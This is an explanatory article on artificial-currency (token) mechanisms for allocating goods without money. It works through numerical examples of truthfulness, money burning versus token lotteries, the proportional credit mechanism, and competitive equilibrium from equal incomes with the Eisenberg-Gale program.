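# Artificial currency in mechanism design: equal budgets, fairness and truthfulness without payments

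## What artificial currency is and what it is meant to achieve

Artificial currency is a unit that buys goods inside one allocation scheme and has no value outside it. It is also called scrip, tokens or credits. The designer gives each participant a budget of these units, and the participants' spending determines who gets what. Universities use such schemes to allocate seats in popular courses, and American food banks use one to bid for donated food. Economists call such a market a pseudo-market.

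Artificial currency is part of mechanism design, the branch of economics and computer science about writing rules for group decisions when each member acts in her own interest and knows things the rule-writer does not. Participants submit reports or bids, and the rules, called the mechanism, determine how goods are allocated based on them and sometimes what each participant pays.

A recent design, from *Online Resource Sharing* (2025), is about as simple as a pseudo-market can be. Several users share one resource over many rounds, and each starts with credits in proportion to her entitlement. In every round, each user bids up to the credits she has left. The highest bidder gets the resource and pays her bid, and the others pay nothing. Users care only about the value of the rounds they win. Because the credits have no worth of their own, they have no fixed scale, as *Robust Pseudo-Markets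 for Reusable Public Resources* (2023) points out, so the designer can choose any convenient total supply. If every user had twice the credits and bid twice as much, the same people would win the same rounds.

### Allocation when nobody can pay

Suppose five teams in a company want the same computing cluster this week. Each team knows how much access matters to it, but the manager who divides up the cluster does not. If the manager asks, every team has a reason to call its work critical. *Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments* (AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2008) describes this problem in shared research computers, where schedulers with priority queues had no automatic way to stop users from inflating the priority of their jobs, and administrators ended up settling the conflicts by hand. Giving everyone an equal share at the same time creates another problem. As demand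 rises, each share shrinks while the overhead of running a job stays the same, until the shares are too small to be useful.

The textbook remedy is to charge real money, but in many settings a designer cannot do so. Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013), in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, cite legal barriers in organ donation and ethical ones in political decisions, and add that payments over the internet raise security and banking problems. A peer-to-peer network may not have a currency yet. Guo and Conitzer (2010), in *Strategy-proof Allocation of Multiple Items between Two Agents without Payments or Priors*, list this case alongside legal bans and inconvenience. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, use the example of the company's teams. Charging the teams in dollars would mostly move money between accounts of one firm. Fairness can also be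 a reason to avoid real money, because what a person will pay depends on her wealth as well as her needs. A food bank in a poor district would repeatedly lose auctions to one with rich donors.

### What real payments do for a designer

To see what the designer gives up, suppose an hour on a shared machine is worth $10 to Dana, $7 to Eli and $4 to Fay. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, each person submits a bid that the others cannot see. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

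- All three bid honestly: Dana wins, pays $7 and comes out $3 ahead.
- Dana shades her bid: nothing changes until she drops below $7, and then she loses the hour and the $3 with it.
- Eli exaggerates: nothing changes until he passes $10, and then he pays $10 for an hour worth $7 to him.

Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) chose a sealed-bid second-price auction for *Spawn*, which sells idle time on a network of workstations, because no bidder gains by bidding anything but their true value.

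Dollars put Dana's and Eli's wishes on one scale, since each bid stands for other things the bidder would go without. They also make lying costly, because Eli's exaggeration loses him $3 that he could have spent on lunch. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism extends this approach to many goods at once. Each participant pays for the loss that her presence causes the others, so Dana pays $7 because she deprives Eli of an hour worth $7 to him. The mechanism picks the allocation with the largest total value, and honest reporting is everyone's best choice.

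Without payments, neither job gets done. Guo and Conitzer illustrate the problem of scale by imagining that one person's value for every item doubles. Every outcome is then worth twice as much to her, but she ranks the outcomes the same way, so she behaves exactly as before under any mechanism. Only the ratios between her values are therefore informative. A designer can learn that she wants one item four times as much as another, but not whether she wants it more than her neighbour does.

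Artificial currency is meant to recover some of the incentive for honesty that real payments provide. Tokens spent on one good cannot be spent on another, so exaggerating its need for a shared cluster this week leaves a team with less access next week. Because tokens are worthless outside the scheme, this works only if there is more than one thing to buy, either at once or over time. Tokens must also be scarce. AuYoung and colleagues warn that users who can obtain them easily will bid the maximum every time, and that a virtual currency has to be "real enough" for people to mind spending it.

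### The terms, and an equal split for Ann and Ben

Ann and Ben have to share two goods. Ann values the whole of good 1 at 80 points and the whole of good 2 at 20. Ben values them at 40 and 60. Each person's points are on a private scale, so Ann's mean only that she wants good 1 four times as much as good 2. In later sections, Ann and Ben also hold 100 tokens each.

Both goods are *divisible*, meaning the designer can split them into fractions of any size, as with processor time or water. For an indivisible good, such as a seat in a class, Guo and Conitzer interpret the fraction as a probability, so half a seat means a 50% chance of getting it.

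Values are *additive* when a bundle is worth the sum of its parts. If a person gets a fraction x₁ of good 1 and x₂ of good 2, and values the whole goods at v₁ and v₂, her bundle is worth x₁v₁ + x₂v₂. Half of good 1 and all of good 2 would give Ann 40 + 20 = 60 points. The assumption of additivity can fail. For example, a computing job that needs two gigabytes of memory for every processor gains nothing from more processors without more memory. Cole and colleagues treat such fixed-ratio needs as a separate class of valuations.

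A mechanism is *truthful*, or strategy-proof, if no participant can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the true values are and whatever the others report. If a lie is profitable in even one case, the mechanism is not truthful. The second-price auction is truthful, but a rule that gives each good to whoever reports the higher value for it is not. With honest reports, Ann gets good 1 and Ben gets good 2, but Ben can get both by claiming that good 1 is worth 90 to him.

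The remaining terms describe allocations instead of rules. An allocation is *Pareto efficient* if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Giving Ann good 2 and Ben good 1 is not Pareto efficient, because swapping the goods would raise Ann from 20 points to 80 and Ben from 40 to 60. Pareto efficiency alone is a weak requirement. Giving Ann everything satisfies it, since any change would take something from her.

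An allocation is *envy-free* if no participant prefers another's bundle to her own. Giving good 1 to Ann and good 2 to Ben is envy-free because Ann values good 1 at 80 points and good 2 at 20, while Ben values good 2 at 60 and good 1 at 40.

The *proportional guarantee* promises each of n participants at least 1/n of the value she places on all the goods together. For Ann and Ben that is 50 points out of 100. With two people, additive values and nothing left over, the guarantee is equivalent to the absence of envy. With three people, a participant can receive her guaranteed share and still envy someone. If she values three goods at 40, 50 and 10 and receives the one worth 40, she has more than a third of her total but envies whoever got the one worth 50. Despite the similar name, the *proportionally fair* allocation discussed later is a different idea. Cole and colleagues note that it implies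 the proportional guarantee and is much more demanding.

The simplest way to treat Ann and Ben alike is to cut both goods in half. Ann gets ½ × 80 + ½ × 20 = 50 points. Ben gets ½ × 40 + ½ × 60 = 50 points. This is how the equal split compares with the other allocations above:

| Allocation | Ann | Ben | Pareto efficient | Envy-free | Proportional guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each good to each | 50 | 50 | no | yes | yes |
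| Good 1 to Ann, good 2 to Ben | 80 | 60 | yes | yes | yes |
| Good 2 to Ann, good 1 to Ben | 20 | 40 | no | no | no |
| Everything to Ann | 100 | 0 | yes | no | no |

The equal split is trivially truthful, because the designer never asks for a report. It also creates no envy, because everyone gets the same bundle. But it ignores the differences in what Ann and Ben want. If Ann trades her half of good 2, worth 10 to her and 30 to Ben, for his half of good 1, worth 20 to him and 40 to her, her total value rises to 80 and his rises to 60.

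The waste from an equal split depends on how much people's tastes differ. If we accept adding Ann's points to Ben's, the split yields 100 of a possible 140 points, or about 71%. Guo and Conitzer show that for two people whose values add up to the same total, an equal split always yields at least half of the largest possible sum, and sometimes exactly half. The worst case occurs when one person values only good 1 and the other values only good 2, so each gets half of what she wants and half of a good that is useless to her.

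A mechanism with tokens is worth using only if it beats the benchmark of 50 points each, which is hard to do without giving Ann or Ben a reason to lie.

### Where the idea came from

The earliest computer market that AuYoung and colleagues know of ran at Harvard in the 1960s. Ivan Sutherland was in charge of a PDP-1, an early interactive computer that only one person could use at a time. He gave users a currency called yen, which they bid for blocks of time. The price of an hour moved with demand, and the scheme avoided the swings in use that monthly arrangements often caused. Sutherland published the method in 1968 as *A futures market in computer time*. *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (Ygge and Akkermans, 2011) reports that his users gradually learned to bid properly.

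The budgets were not equal. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Ivan Sutherland* (2017), Sutherland recalls that anyone who came in got a low level of access and that more important projects got more yen. He also recalls that the machine ran day and night, including holidays, and that the Air Force called to say "There's no need to falsify these records." This is weak evidence that the market worked, because a rare machine with three display screens might have been just as busy under any scheme, and Sutherland was describing events from half a century earlier.

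Meanwhile, economists were studying what happens when budgets are equal. In a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, everyone has the same amount to spend and prices settle where the market clears. Cole and colleagues trace the idea to work by Eisenberg in 1961, Varian in 1974, and Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979. These economists were interested in fairness, whereas Sutherland had wanted to put a laboratory's priorities into effect.

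Computer scientists went on building markets. *An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems* (2012) lists a 1988 proposal to schedule processors by market, a 1996 database system that used a market to run its queries, and several networks that used scrip to discourage members from taking without giving. It also notes that few people had studied how such systems behave. AuYoung and colleagues, who had deployed two markets for research computers, admitted in 2008 that the approach had not yet caught on. Many users were not used to expressing their needs as amounts of currency, and some preferred a simple queue.

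The theory of mechanisms without money took its present form in computer science at about the same time. Procaccia and Tennenholtz released an early version of their paper in November 2008, though others usually date it to 2009, and the journal version followed in 2013. Until then, research on truthful algorithms had nearly always assumed payments. Economists had long studied mechanisms without payments, but they tended to ask only whether an outcome was efficient, not how far short it fell. Procaccia and Tennenholtz proposed accepting a worse outcome to get truthfulness, and measuring the loss as a ratio.

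Procaccia and Tennenholtz studied where to place a public facility, such as a library on a long street. If the council wants to minimize the total walking distance, it can build at the home of the median resident, and nobody gains by giving a false address. If it wants to minimize the longest walk, it should build midway between the two outermost homes, but then a resident can gain by lying. With homes at 0 and 10, the library goes to 5, but the resident at 10 can claim to live at 20 and move the library to her own address. They proved that a truthful deterministic rule can keep the longest walk within twice the optimum and cannot guarantee anything better. A truthful randomized rule can reduce that factor to 3/2.

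The committee that gave the paper a prize in 2020 credited it with being the first to formally initiate the field, in a citation reproduced in the Technion's *Prof. Moshe Tennenholtz receives the 2020 IFAAMAS Influential Paper Award*. Procaccia and Tennenholtz point to several earlier papers with mechanisms of this kind, and claim only to have stated the programme explicitly. A library is also an easier case, because neighbours can agree on where it should go. When people divide private goods, Ben can't have whatever Ann gets. Guo and Conitzer took the programme to that harder case in 2010, using what they called an artificial currency. Two years later Cole and colleagues connected it to the older economics by taking the equal-incomes allocation as the measure of what each person deserves and asking how much of it a truthful mechanism can deliver when nobody pays.

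## Deciding whether artificial currency fits: why participants spend it all and what that reveals

Whether tokens suit a problem depends on how people behave with money that is useless elsewhere. A designer has to decide this before working out how to price goods in tokens.

Suppose Ann has 100 tokens and all of good 1 costs 125. If she spends 75 tokens on 60% of it, she gets 48 points and has 25 tokens left, which are worthless once the market closes. They could have bought her another 20% of the good, worth 16 more points. As long as Ann wants more of some good and can buy it in small amounts, she can improve on any bundle that leaves tokens unspent, so her best affordable bundle costs exactly 100 tokens.

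With real money she would behave differently. If the whole of good 1 were worth $80 to her and cost $125, she would buy none of it and keep her cash, because each 1% would cost her $1.25 and be worth 80 cents. A buyer with real money chooses the fractions x₁ and x₂ to maximize

v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ − (p₁x₁ + p₂x₂),

where v₁ and v₂ are her values for the whole goods and p₁ and p₂ their prices. A buyer with a budget of B tokens maximizes only v₁x₁ + v₂x₂, subject to p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ ≤ B. The cost limits what she can buy but takes nothing away from her enjoyment of it. High token prices therefore never persuade her to keep her tokens. They only push her towards whichever good gives her more points per token.

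A bidder with dollars loses nothing if she misses out on an item priced at exactly her value. But Babaioff, Nisan and Talgam-Cohen (2017) point out in *Competitive Equilibrium with Indivisible Goods and Generic Budgets* that a bidder with tokens is not content to lose even when the price equals her whole budget.

### Why the number of tokens does not matter

The designer can choose any convenient supply of tokens. If everyone gets 1,000 tokens instead of 100 and every price rises tenfold, Ann's budget constraint becomes 10p₁x₁ + 10p₂x₂ ≤ 10B, which is the old one with both sides multiplied by ten. She and Ben therefore buy what they bought before.

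This holds only if everyone's budget grows by the same factor. Giving Ann alone ten times as many tokens would shift goods towards her. It can also fail when a rule sets an amount in tokens that doesn't grow with the budgets. For example, Kellogg's *Bidding and Registration Rules*, which govern course bidding at Northwestern University's business school, set a minimum bid of one point. That minimum hardly matters to full-time students, who get 1,000 points for each quarter in which they bid, but it would matter a great deal if they got five.

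### When participants keep some of their budget

Some participants have currency left after getting everything they want. At Kellogg, a full class costs each student the lowest successful bid, a class with empty seats is free, and a full-time student can bid on at most five credits at a time. A student whose favourite classes all have empty seats therefore gets her whole schedule for free. Full-time students cannot carry points over to the next year, so any they have left expire.

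A student may also have too few tokens left to buy anything. If she has 100 tokens and buys a seat for 70, and the cheapest other seat costs 40, she can't spend her last 30. Babaioff and colleagues show that the analysis can still hold if everyone gets at least one item. The designer can raise the price of something the student already holds until her bundle costs exactly her budget. She can still afford the bundle, nothing else has become cheaper, and the higher price gives nobody else a reason to want the item. This requires a separate price for each item. If all the seats in a course have one price, raising it to use up one student's tokens may make the course too expensive for another.

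The most important exception is currency that people can save. The food banks that bid for donated food save their shares until something they badly need comes up. Because a saved share can buy food later, a food bank will let a truckload go if the price is too high, much as a buyer with dollars would. The shares still have no use outside the market, but the food bank can spend them over many auctions instead of one. The economist Canice Prendergast, who helped set up this market, warns in an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business that saving depends on trust. Bidders who doubted that the auctions would continue would have good reason to spend all their shares immediately, regardless of what they needed.

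### Why tokens keep their value on the last day

An old puzzle in economics suggests that such a currency should never work. *Exchanging Goods Using Valuable Money* (Howard, 2016) illustrates it with castaways who each have a box of perishable food and know that a boat will rescue them in a week. Money would make it easier to swap food, so a committee considers printing banknotes. But nobody wants to be holding banknotes when the boat arrives, so nobody will give up an apple for them. If the boat were due in two weeks instead, sellers in the second week would still refuse the notes, and sellers in the first week would foresee this and refuse them too. The same reasoning applies to any length of stay, as long as the last day is known.

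This argument, however, assumes that the castaways are selling to each other. Howard notes that paper money keeps its value if people can use it to buy something valuable from its issuer. In a pseudo-market, the designer holds the goods and accepts only tokens for them, so a token still buys a piece of good 1 on the last day. The designer does not mind ending up with worthless tokens, because she wanted to allocate the goods, not to get paid for them.

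Sales between participants lack this protection. Food banks can also auction their own surplus for shares, but they would have no reason to if they knew that today's auction was the last.

For the castaways, Howard proposes a central bank that gives everyone tokens and collects a purchase tax payable only in tokens. Prices are proportional to the number of tokens the bank issues to each trader. To discourage hoarding, the bank can let tokens expire or issue slightly more of them each period.

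### What spending reveals

Because everyone spends her whole budget, the designer learns nothing from the total, only from how each person divides it, and even that can be imprecise. Suppose two goods cost 100 tokens each and Ann spends everything on good 1. The designer learns that Ann likes good 1 at least as much as good 2, but Ann would have done the same with values of 51 and 49 as with 80 and 20. Different prices would narrow the range of possible values.

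Guo and Conitzer's doubling argument implies that no prices will reveal how badly Ann needs the goods overall. The budgets do not reveal it either, because the designer sets them before anyone knows how urgent each person's needs will be. A team whose project will fail without the computing cluster has the same 100 tokens as a team with a mild preference for it, and both spend them all.

An institution that wants to measure need without collecting money can make people waste something instead. Economists call these hurdles ordeals, and they include waiting for medical treatment and filling in long forms for public benefits. Computers can also impose them by delaying a user's traffic or making the sender of an email solve a pointless calculation. In *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning*, Hartline and Roughgarden (2008) study ordeals as payments that nobody receives. They judge such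 mechanisms by residual surplus, also called consumer surplus, which is the value of the goods participants get minus the value of what they waste.

Whether burning is worthwhile depends on how far apart people's values are. In the earlier example, without Fay, an hour of computer time is worth $10 to Dana and $7 to Eli. If the winner of a second-price auction has to burn her payment, Dana wins and wastes $7 worth of effort, for a net gain of $3. A coin toss wastes nothing and yields $8.50 on average. If the hour were worth $2 to Eli, the auction would yield $8 and the coin toss would average $6. With two people, the coin toss is better whenever the higher value is less than three times the lower one.

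For larger groups, Hartline and Roughgarden look at the hazard rate of the distribution of values, which is the density of values at v divided by the share of people with values above v. If the hazard rate rises with v, very high values are rare and not far above high ones, and a free lottery is optimal. If it falls, someone who values the good at more than $10 may well value it at far more, and the burnt auction is optimal. If it rises at some values and falls at others, the best rule mixes the two.

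### One good: tokens are no better than a lottery

*Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (Cai, Li and Wu, 2026) compares burning with tokens directly. In one example, N people want a single good, and each independently values it at N with probability 1/N and at 1 otherwise. If N is 10, one person in ten, on average, values the good at 10.

With tokens, a person who values the good at 10 and a person who values it at 1 both want the highest possible chance of winning it. If they have the same budget and face the same rivals, they have the same options and rank them in the same way, so neither can get a better chance than the other. The winner's average value is therefore no higher than anyone's average value, which is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Drawing lots already achieves this, and no artificial-currency mechanism can do better.

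Money burning does better. Go through the ten people in a fixed order and give the good to the first who says that it is worth 10 to her, on condition that she burns 1. Someone with a value of 1 gains nothing by lying, because she would burn as much as she got. Someone with a value of 10 comes out 9 ahead. The chance that at least one of the ten has a high value is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so the expected surplus is 0.65 × 9, or about 5.9. The gap widens as the group grows:

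| Expected surplus from one good | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Any artificial-currency mechanism, at most | 1.9 | 1.99 |
| Burning 1 to claim a high value | 5.9 | 62.8 |
| A designer who knows everyone's value | 6.9 | 63.8 |

The example favours burning because everyone in it suffers equally from the same ordeal. Hartline and Roughgarden assume that the designer knows what each person loses by burning, and they acknowledge that in a computer network she may not. Queues have this problem too. Suppose a retired man values the good at 5 and an hour of his time at 1, while a nurse values the good at 60 and an hour at 20. He will queue for up to five hours and she for only three, so the queue favours the person who values the good less. *Equitable screening* (2024) models this by making waiting more burdensome for richer people and payments more burdensome for poorer ones. *Prices vs. Quantities*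 (2026) considers a designer who knows how long people are willing to wait and how burdensome waiting is for them on average, but not how the two are related. Under the paper's robustness criterion, her best rule is to allocate at random and make nobody wait.

### Many goods: burning does badly

Cai and colleagues also construct the opposite case. There are as many goods as people, say 1,024 of each. Each person's value for each good is drawn independently from the whole numbers from 0 to 10. Half of all values are at least 1, a quarter are at least 2, and so on, until only one in 1,024 is a 10. Values are additive.

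Suppose the designer runs a separate money-burning auction for each good. With 1,024 bidders, the two highest values for a good are usually both close to 10, so a winner who burns the runner-up's bid loses most of her gain. Cai and colleagues prove that even the best auction for a single good leaves at most 2 points of surplus on average, so the separate auctions leave at most 2 points per person.

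Suppose instead that everyone names her favourite good, and each good goes to a random person among those who named it. Nobody burns anything, and it is as if each person had one token to place on one good. About 63% of people value at least one good at 10, and each person has a 63% chance of winning the good she names. The average value is therefore at least 0.63 × 0.63 × 10, or about 4 points per person, twice the most possible with the separate auctions.

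This advantage grows slowly. Doubling the number of people and goods adds about 0.4 points to the guaranteed figure, so it takes about a million of each to get from 4 points to 8. In the single-good example, by contrast, the advantage of burning grows almost in proportion to the number of people.

But real problems may not need a thousand goods. In *No Screening is More Efficient with Multiple Objects*, Noda and Okada (2024) simulated markets with twice as many people as goods, where each person wanted only one good. They compared the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, with all payments burnt, to a rule that burns nothing and lets people choose in an order unrelated to their values. Burning was optimal with one good, but free choice did better with three or more. With six or more, a computer search for the best possible mechanism barely improved on free choice. People who can choose among many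 goods nearly always find one they like, so few people are worth screening out.

People must see the goods as different. If someone who likes one appointment likes them all, choosing from a hundred is little better than being offered one, and the case for free choice weakens. Noda and Okada apply the idea to vaccination. A health authority would invite people in turn to choose from the remaining slots. It would break ties within each priority group by a rule unrelated to speed, rather than release all the appointments at once and reward whoever clicks fastest.

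*Screening with tolls and damages* (2025) defends waste on the different ground that an ordeal can steer people towards different goods as well as decide who gets one. If a popular clinic has a longer wait, for instance, patients with only a slight preference for it may go elsewhere. Noda and Okada prove that such steering adds nothing in a large market if the values are independent and their distribution satisfies a technical condition, and they give a counterexample where that condition fails.

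### The better of the two

Tokens fail when people differ mainly in how much they need one item, and separate burning auctions can fail when there are many items. Cai and colleagues prove that in every case, at least one of the two does not fail badly.

Their token scheme is called the *proportional credit mechanism*. The designer fixes a budget Bᵢ for each person i. After learning her values, each person divides her budget among the goods, placing bᵢⱼ credits on good j. The good then goes to one person at random, and i wins it with probability

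(hⱼ/n + bᵢⱼ) / (hⱼ + total credits that all n people place on good j).

The small number hⱼ is a free "seed" that the designer splits equally among everyone to ensure that an equilibrium exists. Apart from the seeds, a person's chance of winning a good is her share of the credits placed on it.

For example, suppose Ann and Ben divide their 100 tokens in proportion to their values. Ann places 80 on good 1 and 20 on good 2, and Ben places 40 and 60. Ignoring the seeds, Ann wins good 1 with probability 80/120 and good 2 with probability 20/80, which is worth 53.3 + 5 = 58.3 points to her. Ben's chances are worth 13.3 + 45 = 58.3 points to him. Both do better than the 50 points they would get from an equal split. Ann could gain a little more by moving some tokens to good 1, so these bids are not in equilibrium. The theorem is about equilibrium bids, where nobody can gain by changing her own bids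 given what she expects of the others.

The benchmark is the largest expected surplus that any mechanism could achieve if it burned whatever it charged and never paid participants. The better of separate money-burning auctions and the proportional credit mechanism reaches at least 1/3.80 of this benchmark, or about 26%. For additive values, the factor of 3.80 can be brought arbitrarily close to 3. The credit mechanism's part of the guarantee holds in every equilibrium.

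The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Goods are indivisible, and each adds less to a person's bundle the more she already has (or the same amount, if values are additive).
- Values depend on a separate piece of private information for each person and each good, and all of these are statistically independent.
- The designer knows the distributions that they come from. She needs them to choose between the two mechanisms and, in general, to set the budgets.
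- If values are not additive, each person can win at most one good in the money-burning auctions.

If people look alike in advance, meaning that their values come from the same distributions, equal budgets are enough.

The proof takes the best possible mechanism and splits each person's average gain from it into a stable part and a variation. The stable part is the average of the smaller gain in two cases drawn independently at random, and the variation is half the average difference between the two gains. For example, if a person gains 10 in one case out of ten and 0 otherwise, her average gain is 1, the stable part is 10 × 1/100 = 0.1, and the variation is 0.9. The two parts add up to the average gain because the smaller of two numbers is their average minus half their difference.

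Tokens handle the stable part. A good's price is the number of credits that others are expected to place on it. A person with budget B can target the bundle that the best mechanism would have given her and divide her credits among its goods in proportion to their prices. If the bundle costs c, she wins each good in it with probability at least B/(B + c), which is at least one half if c is at most B. The best mechanism gives out each good only once, so everyone's target bundles together cost no more than the total supply of credits, counting the seeds. People can therefore afford their targets on average, and in equilibrium nobody does worse than she would by following this plan.

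To turn this into a bound, Cai and colleagues replace the stable part with a slightly larger quantity, the *stable value*. This is the square of the average of √w, where w is the value of the goods that the best mechanism gives her in each case. If budgets are proportional to stable values and seeds are negligible, the credit mechanism delivers at least half of the total stable value.

Burning handles the variation because people with unusually high values are willing to burn more. For additive values, the separate auctions yield at least as much as everyone's variation combined. The optimum is therefore at most the surplus from auctions plus twice the surplus from tokens, which is at most three times the larger of the two surpluses. When extra goods add less and less value, a longer version of the argument gives a factor of 3.80 instead of three.

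Goldner, Lundy and Tsilivis (2026) independently arrived at the same split in *A Constant-Factor Approximation to Multidimensional Consumer Utility*. They study people who each want only one good, and use free lotteries where Cai and colleagues use tokens. The better of lotteries and burnt prices gets within a factor of about 5.67 of the optimum.

A worst-case factor of 3.80 is a weak guarantee, since a designer could still miss almost three-quarters of the attainable surplus. The independence assumption is also strong. A student who wants one finance course probably wants the others too, and a processor may be worth more with extra memory. Cai and colleagues leave both cases open.

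### A test for designers

A designer can begin by counting the goods and the rounds. If there is one good to allocate once, she should hold a lottery, which is at least as good as any token scheme and much easier to run. With several goods, or one good over several rounds, tokens can help, provided that tastes differ. If Ben shared Ann's values of 80 and 20, any division that treated them equally would give each 50 points, which they could get by splitting both goods in half. Likewise, if every team wants the cluster in the same week and has no use for it in any other, tokens cannot help them take turns.

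The designer also has to ask whether it matters how much each person needs the goods overall. Tokens look promising for the manager who divides up the computing cluster, because she allocates time every week and deadlines fall at different times. But if one team's project matters ten times as much to the company as another's, bidding with equal budgets will never reveal it. An ordeal might, if it is about equally burdensome for every team and such projects are rare. If the manager can see the difference herself, she can set the budgets to reflect it, as Sutherland did when he gave more yen to the more important projects.

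## Setting the prices: competitive equilibrium from equal incomes

A designer who uses tokens must also set the prices of the goods. One way is to collect everyone's values, find prices at which people's preferred purchases add up to the goods available, and give people those purchases. With equal budgets, the outcome is called a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes (CEEI). People might misreport their values, but we assume for now that Ann and Ben report theirs honestly.

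Suppose n participants hold B tokens each, and there is one unit of every divisible good. Write pⱼ for the price of good j and xᵢⱼ for the fraction of it that participant i receives. The prices and the allocation form a CEEI if they meet two conditions:

1. Each participant's bundle costs at most B, and no other bundle that costs at most B is worth more to her.
2. Participants together receive no more than one unit of each good, and exactly one unit of each good that has a positive price.

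When Ann picks her best bundle, she considers only the prices and her budget, not the supply of each good. At equilibrium prices, the buyers' separate choices together still match the supply. Economists call any market with fixed budgets and fixed supplies a Fisher market, after Irving Fisher, and CEEI is the case with equal budgets. The broader idea of competitive equilibrium goes back to Léon Walras in the nineteenth century, but nobody knew whether such equilibria existed until the work of Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu in the 1950s (Chen, Jiang and So, 2025, *Accelerated Price Adjustment for Fisher Markets with Exact Recovery of Competitive Equilibrium*).

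### The prices for Ann and Ben

Ann and Ben have 200 tokens between them. If both spend everything and both goods sell out, the two prices must add up to 200.

Ann gets 80/p₁ points per token from good 1 and 20/p₂ from good 2, and she spends all her tokens on whichever gives her more. She therefore buys good 1 if it costs less than four times as much as good 2. Ben gets 40/p₁ and 60/p₂, so he buys good 2 if good 1 costs more than two-thirds as much as good 2. Since the two prices add up to the total budget of 200 tokens, both conditions hold when good 1 costs between 80 and 160. Ann then spends her 100 tokens on good 1 and Ben spends his 100 on good 2, so both goods sell out exactly only if each costs 100.

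No price outside this range clears the market. If good 1 costs less than 80, both people want only good 1, and if it costs more than 160, both want only good 2. At exactly 80 or 160, one person is willing to buy either good, but the other alone wants more of one good than there is.

At prices of 100, Ann buys good 1 and gets 80 points. Ben buys good 2 and gets 60. An equal split would have given them 50 each.

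### When they have to share a good

Now suppose that Ben values good 1 at 60 and good 2 at 40. If both goods were priced at 100, he and Ann would spend all their tokens on good 1, and demand for it would be twice the supply. Its price has to rise until one of them switches, and Ben switches first because his preference for good 1 is weaker. He is indifferent between the goods when good 1 costs one and a half times as much as good 2, as it does at prices of 120 and 80. Ann still wants only good 1, and her 100 tokens buy five-sixths of it. Ben spends 20 tokens on the remaining sixth and 80 on all of good 2.

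Ann gets 66.7 points and Ben gets 10 + 40 = 50, the same as he would get from an equal split, so the whole gain from their different tastes goes to Ann. At these prices, Ben gets half a point per token whatever he buys, so his half of the tokens buys him half of his total value.

### Foley's test and Varian's definition

In 1967 the economist Duncan Foley proposed a test of fairness that does not require comparing Ann's satisfaction with Ben's. Each person imagines herself in everyone else's place. "If no one is willing to change, the allocation is equitable," in the words quoted in *Fairness and externalities* (Velez 2016). The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen had described the idea earlier, after conversations with the physicist Paul Ehrenfest, but Foley made it known, according to *Fair Allocation Rules* (Thomson 2007). The test does not rule out waste, because an equal split always passes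 it.

In *Equity, envy, and efficiency* (1974), Hal Varian reduced Foley's test to a comparison of bundles, which is enough if people do not care what others receive. He called an allocation fair if it passed this test and was also efficient. (Thomson notes that David Schmeidler and Menahem Yaari were already using the word this way in 1971.) Fair allocations exist under standard assumptions, because a market with equal incomes produces one. Everyone starts with an equal share of every good and trades at market prices. Equal shares are worth the same at any prices, so everyone has the same budget.

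Varian also showed that in any efficient allocation of such goods, at least one person envies nobody. If everyone envied someone, we could go from each person to someone they envy until we reached somebody a second time. Giving each person in that circle the bundle they envy would make them all better off, so the allocation could not have been efficient.

### Why the allocation is fair and efficient

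Ben's bundle costs 100 tokens and Ann has 100 tokens, so she could have bought it. She chose her own instead, so it must be worth at least as much to her. The same goes for any two participants, so a CEEI is envy-free. This proof assumes equal budgets, the same prices for everyone and people who care only about their own bundles, but it does not need additive values. Hervés-Beloso, Khan and Moreno-Garcia (2025) point out in *On No-Envy and Fair Allocations in General Equilibrium Theory* that with unequal budgets, a richer person still never envies a poorer one, but a poorer person envies a richer one with the same tastes.

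The average of several people's bundles also costs at most 100 tokens, so by the same argument nobody would prefer the average of any group's bundles to her own.

The proof of the proportional guarantee starts with the sum of the prices. Goods with a positive price sell out, so this sum equals what participants spend, which is at most nB. One nth of every good therefore costs at most B. Each participant could have bought that bundle, so the one she chose is worth at least as much to her. If her values are additive, an nth of every good is worth an nth of her total, and the guarantee follows. It also follows if extra amounts of the goods add less and less value, because the first nth is then worth more than an nth of the whole. It can fail for a team that needs the entire cluster and gets no value from half of it.

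The equilibrium allocation is also efficient. Suppose another allocation gave Ann more than her 80 points and Ben at least his 60. Ann's new bundle would have to cost more than 100 tokens, or she would have bought it already. Ben's would have to cost at least 100, or he could have bought it and spent the leftover tokens to get more than 60 points. Together the new bundles would cost more than 200 tokens, but all the goods cost only 200, so no such allocation exists. The proof also works with unequal budgets, but it assumes that everyone can always use a little more of something.

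Other allocations besides the market's 80 points for Ann and 60 for Ben can be both envy-free and efficient. Ann could also have a sixth of good 2, for 83.3 points to Ben's 50, or Ben could also have three-eighths of good 1, for 75 points to Ann's 50. In favor of the market's allocation, Velez cites Varian's 1976 argument that an equal-income market gives people equal opportunity, because everyone can choose any bundle that 100 tokens can buy, not just the bundles that somebody ends up with. Thomson reports a more technical reason, which is that Xavier Calsamiglia and Alan Kirman proved in 1993 that, in a precise sense, no other procedure finds envy-free and efficient allocations with so little information passing between participants and designer.

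### The Eisenberg-Gale program

Comparing values per token by hand works for two people and two goods. For larger problems, the designer can use an optimization problem that Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale published in 1959:

maximize Σᵢ Bᵢ log vᵢ(xᵢ)

subject to Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every good j, and xᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

Here vᵢ(xᵢ) is the value of participant i's bundle and Bᵢ is her budget. With additive values, vᵢ(xᵢ) = Σⱼ vᵢⱼxᵢⱼ. The logarithm makes a rise from 10 points to 20 count as much as a rise from 40 to 80. It also makes the scale of the points irrelevant, since multiplying all of Ann's values by ten only adds a constant to the objective.

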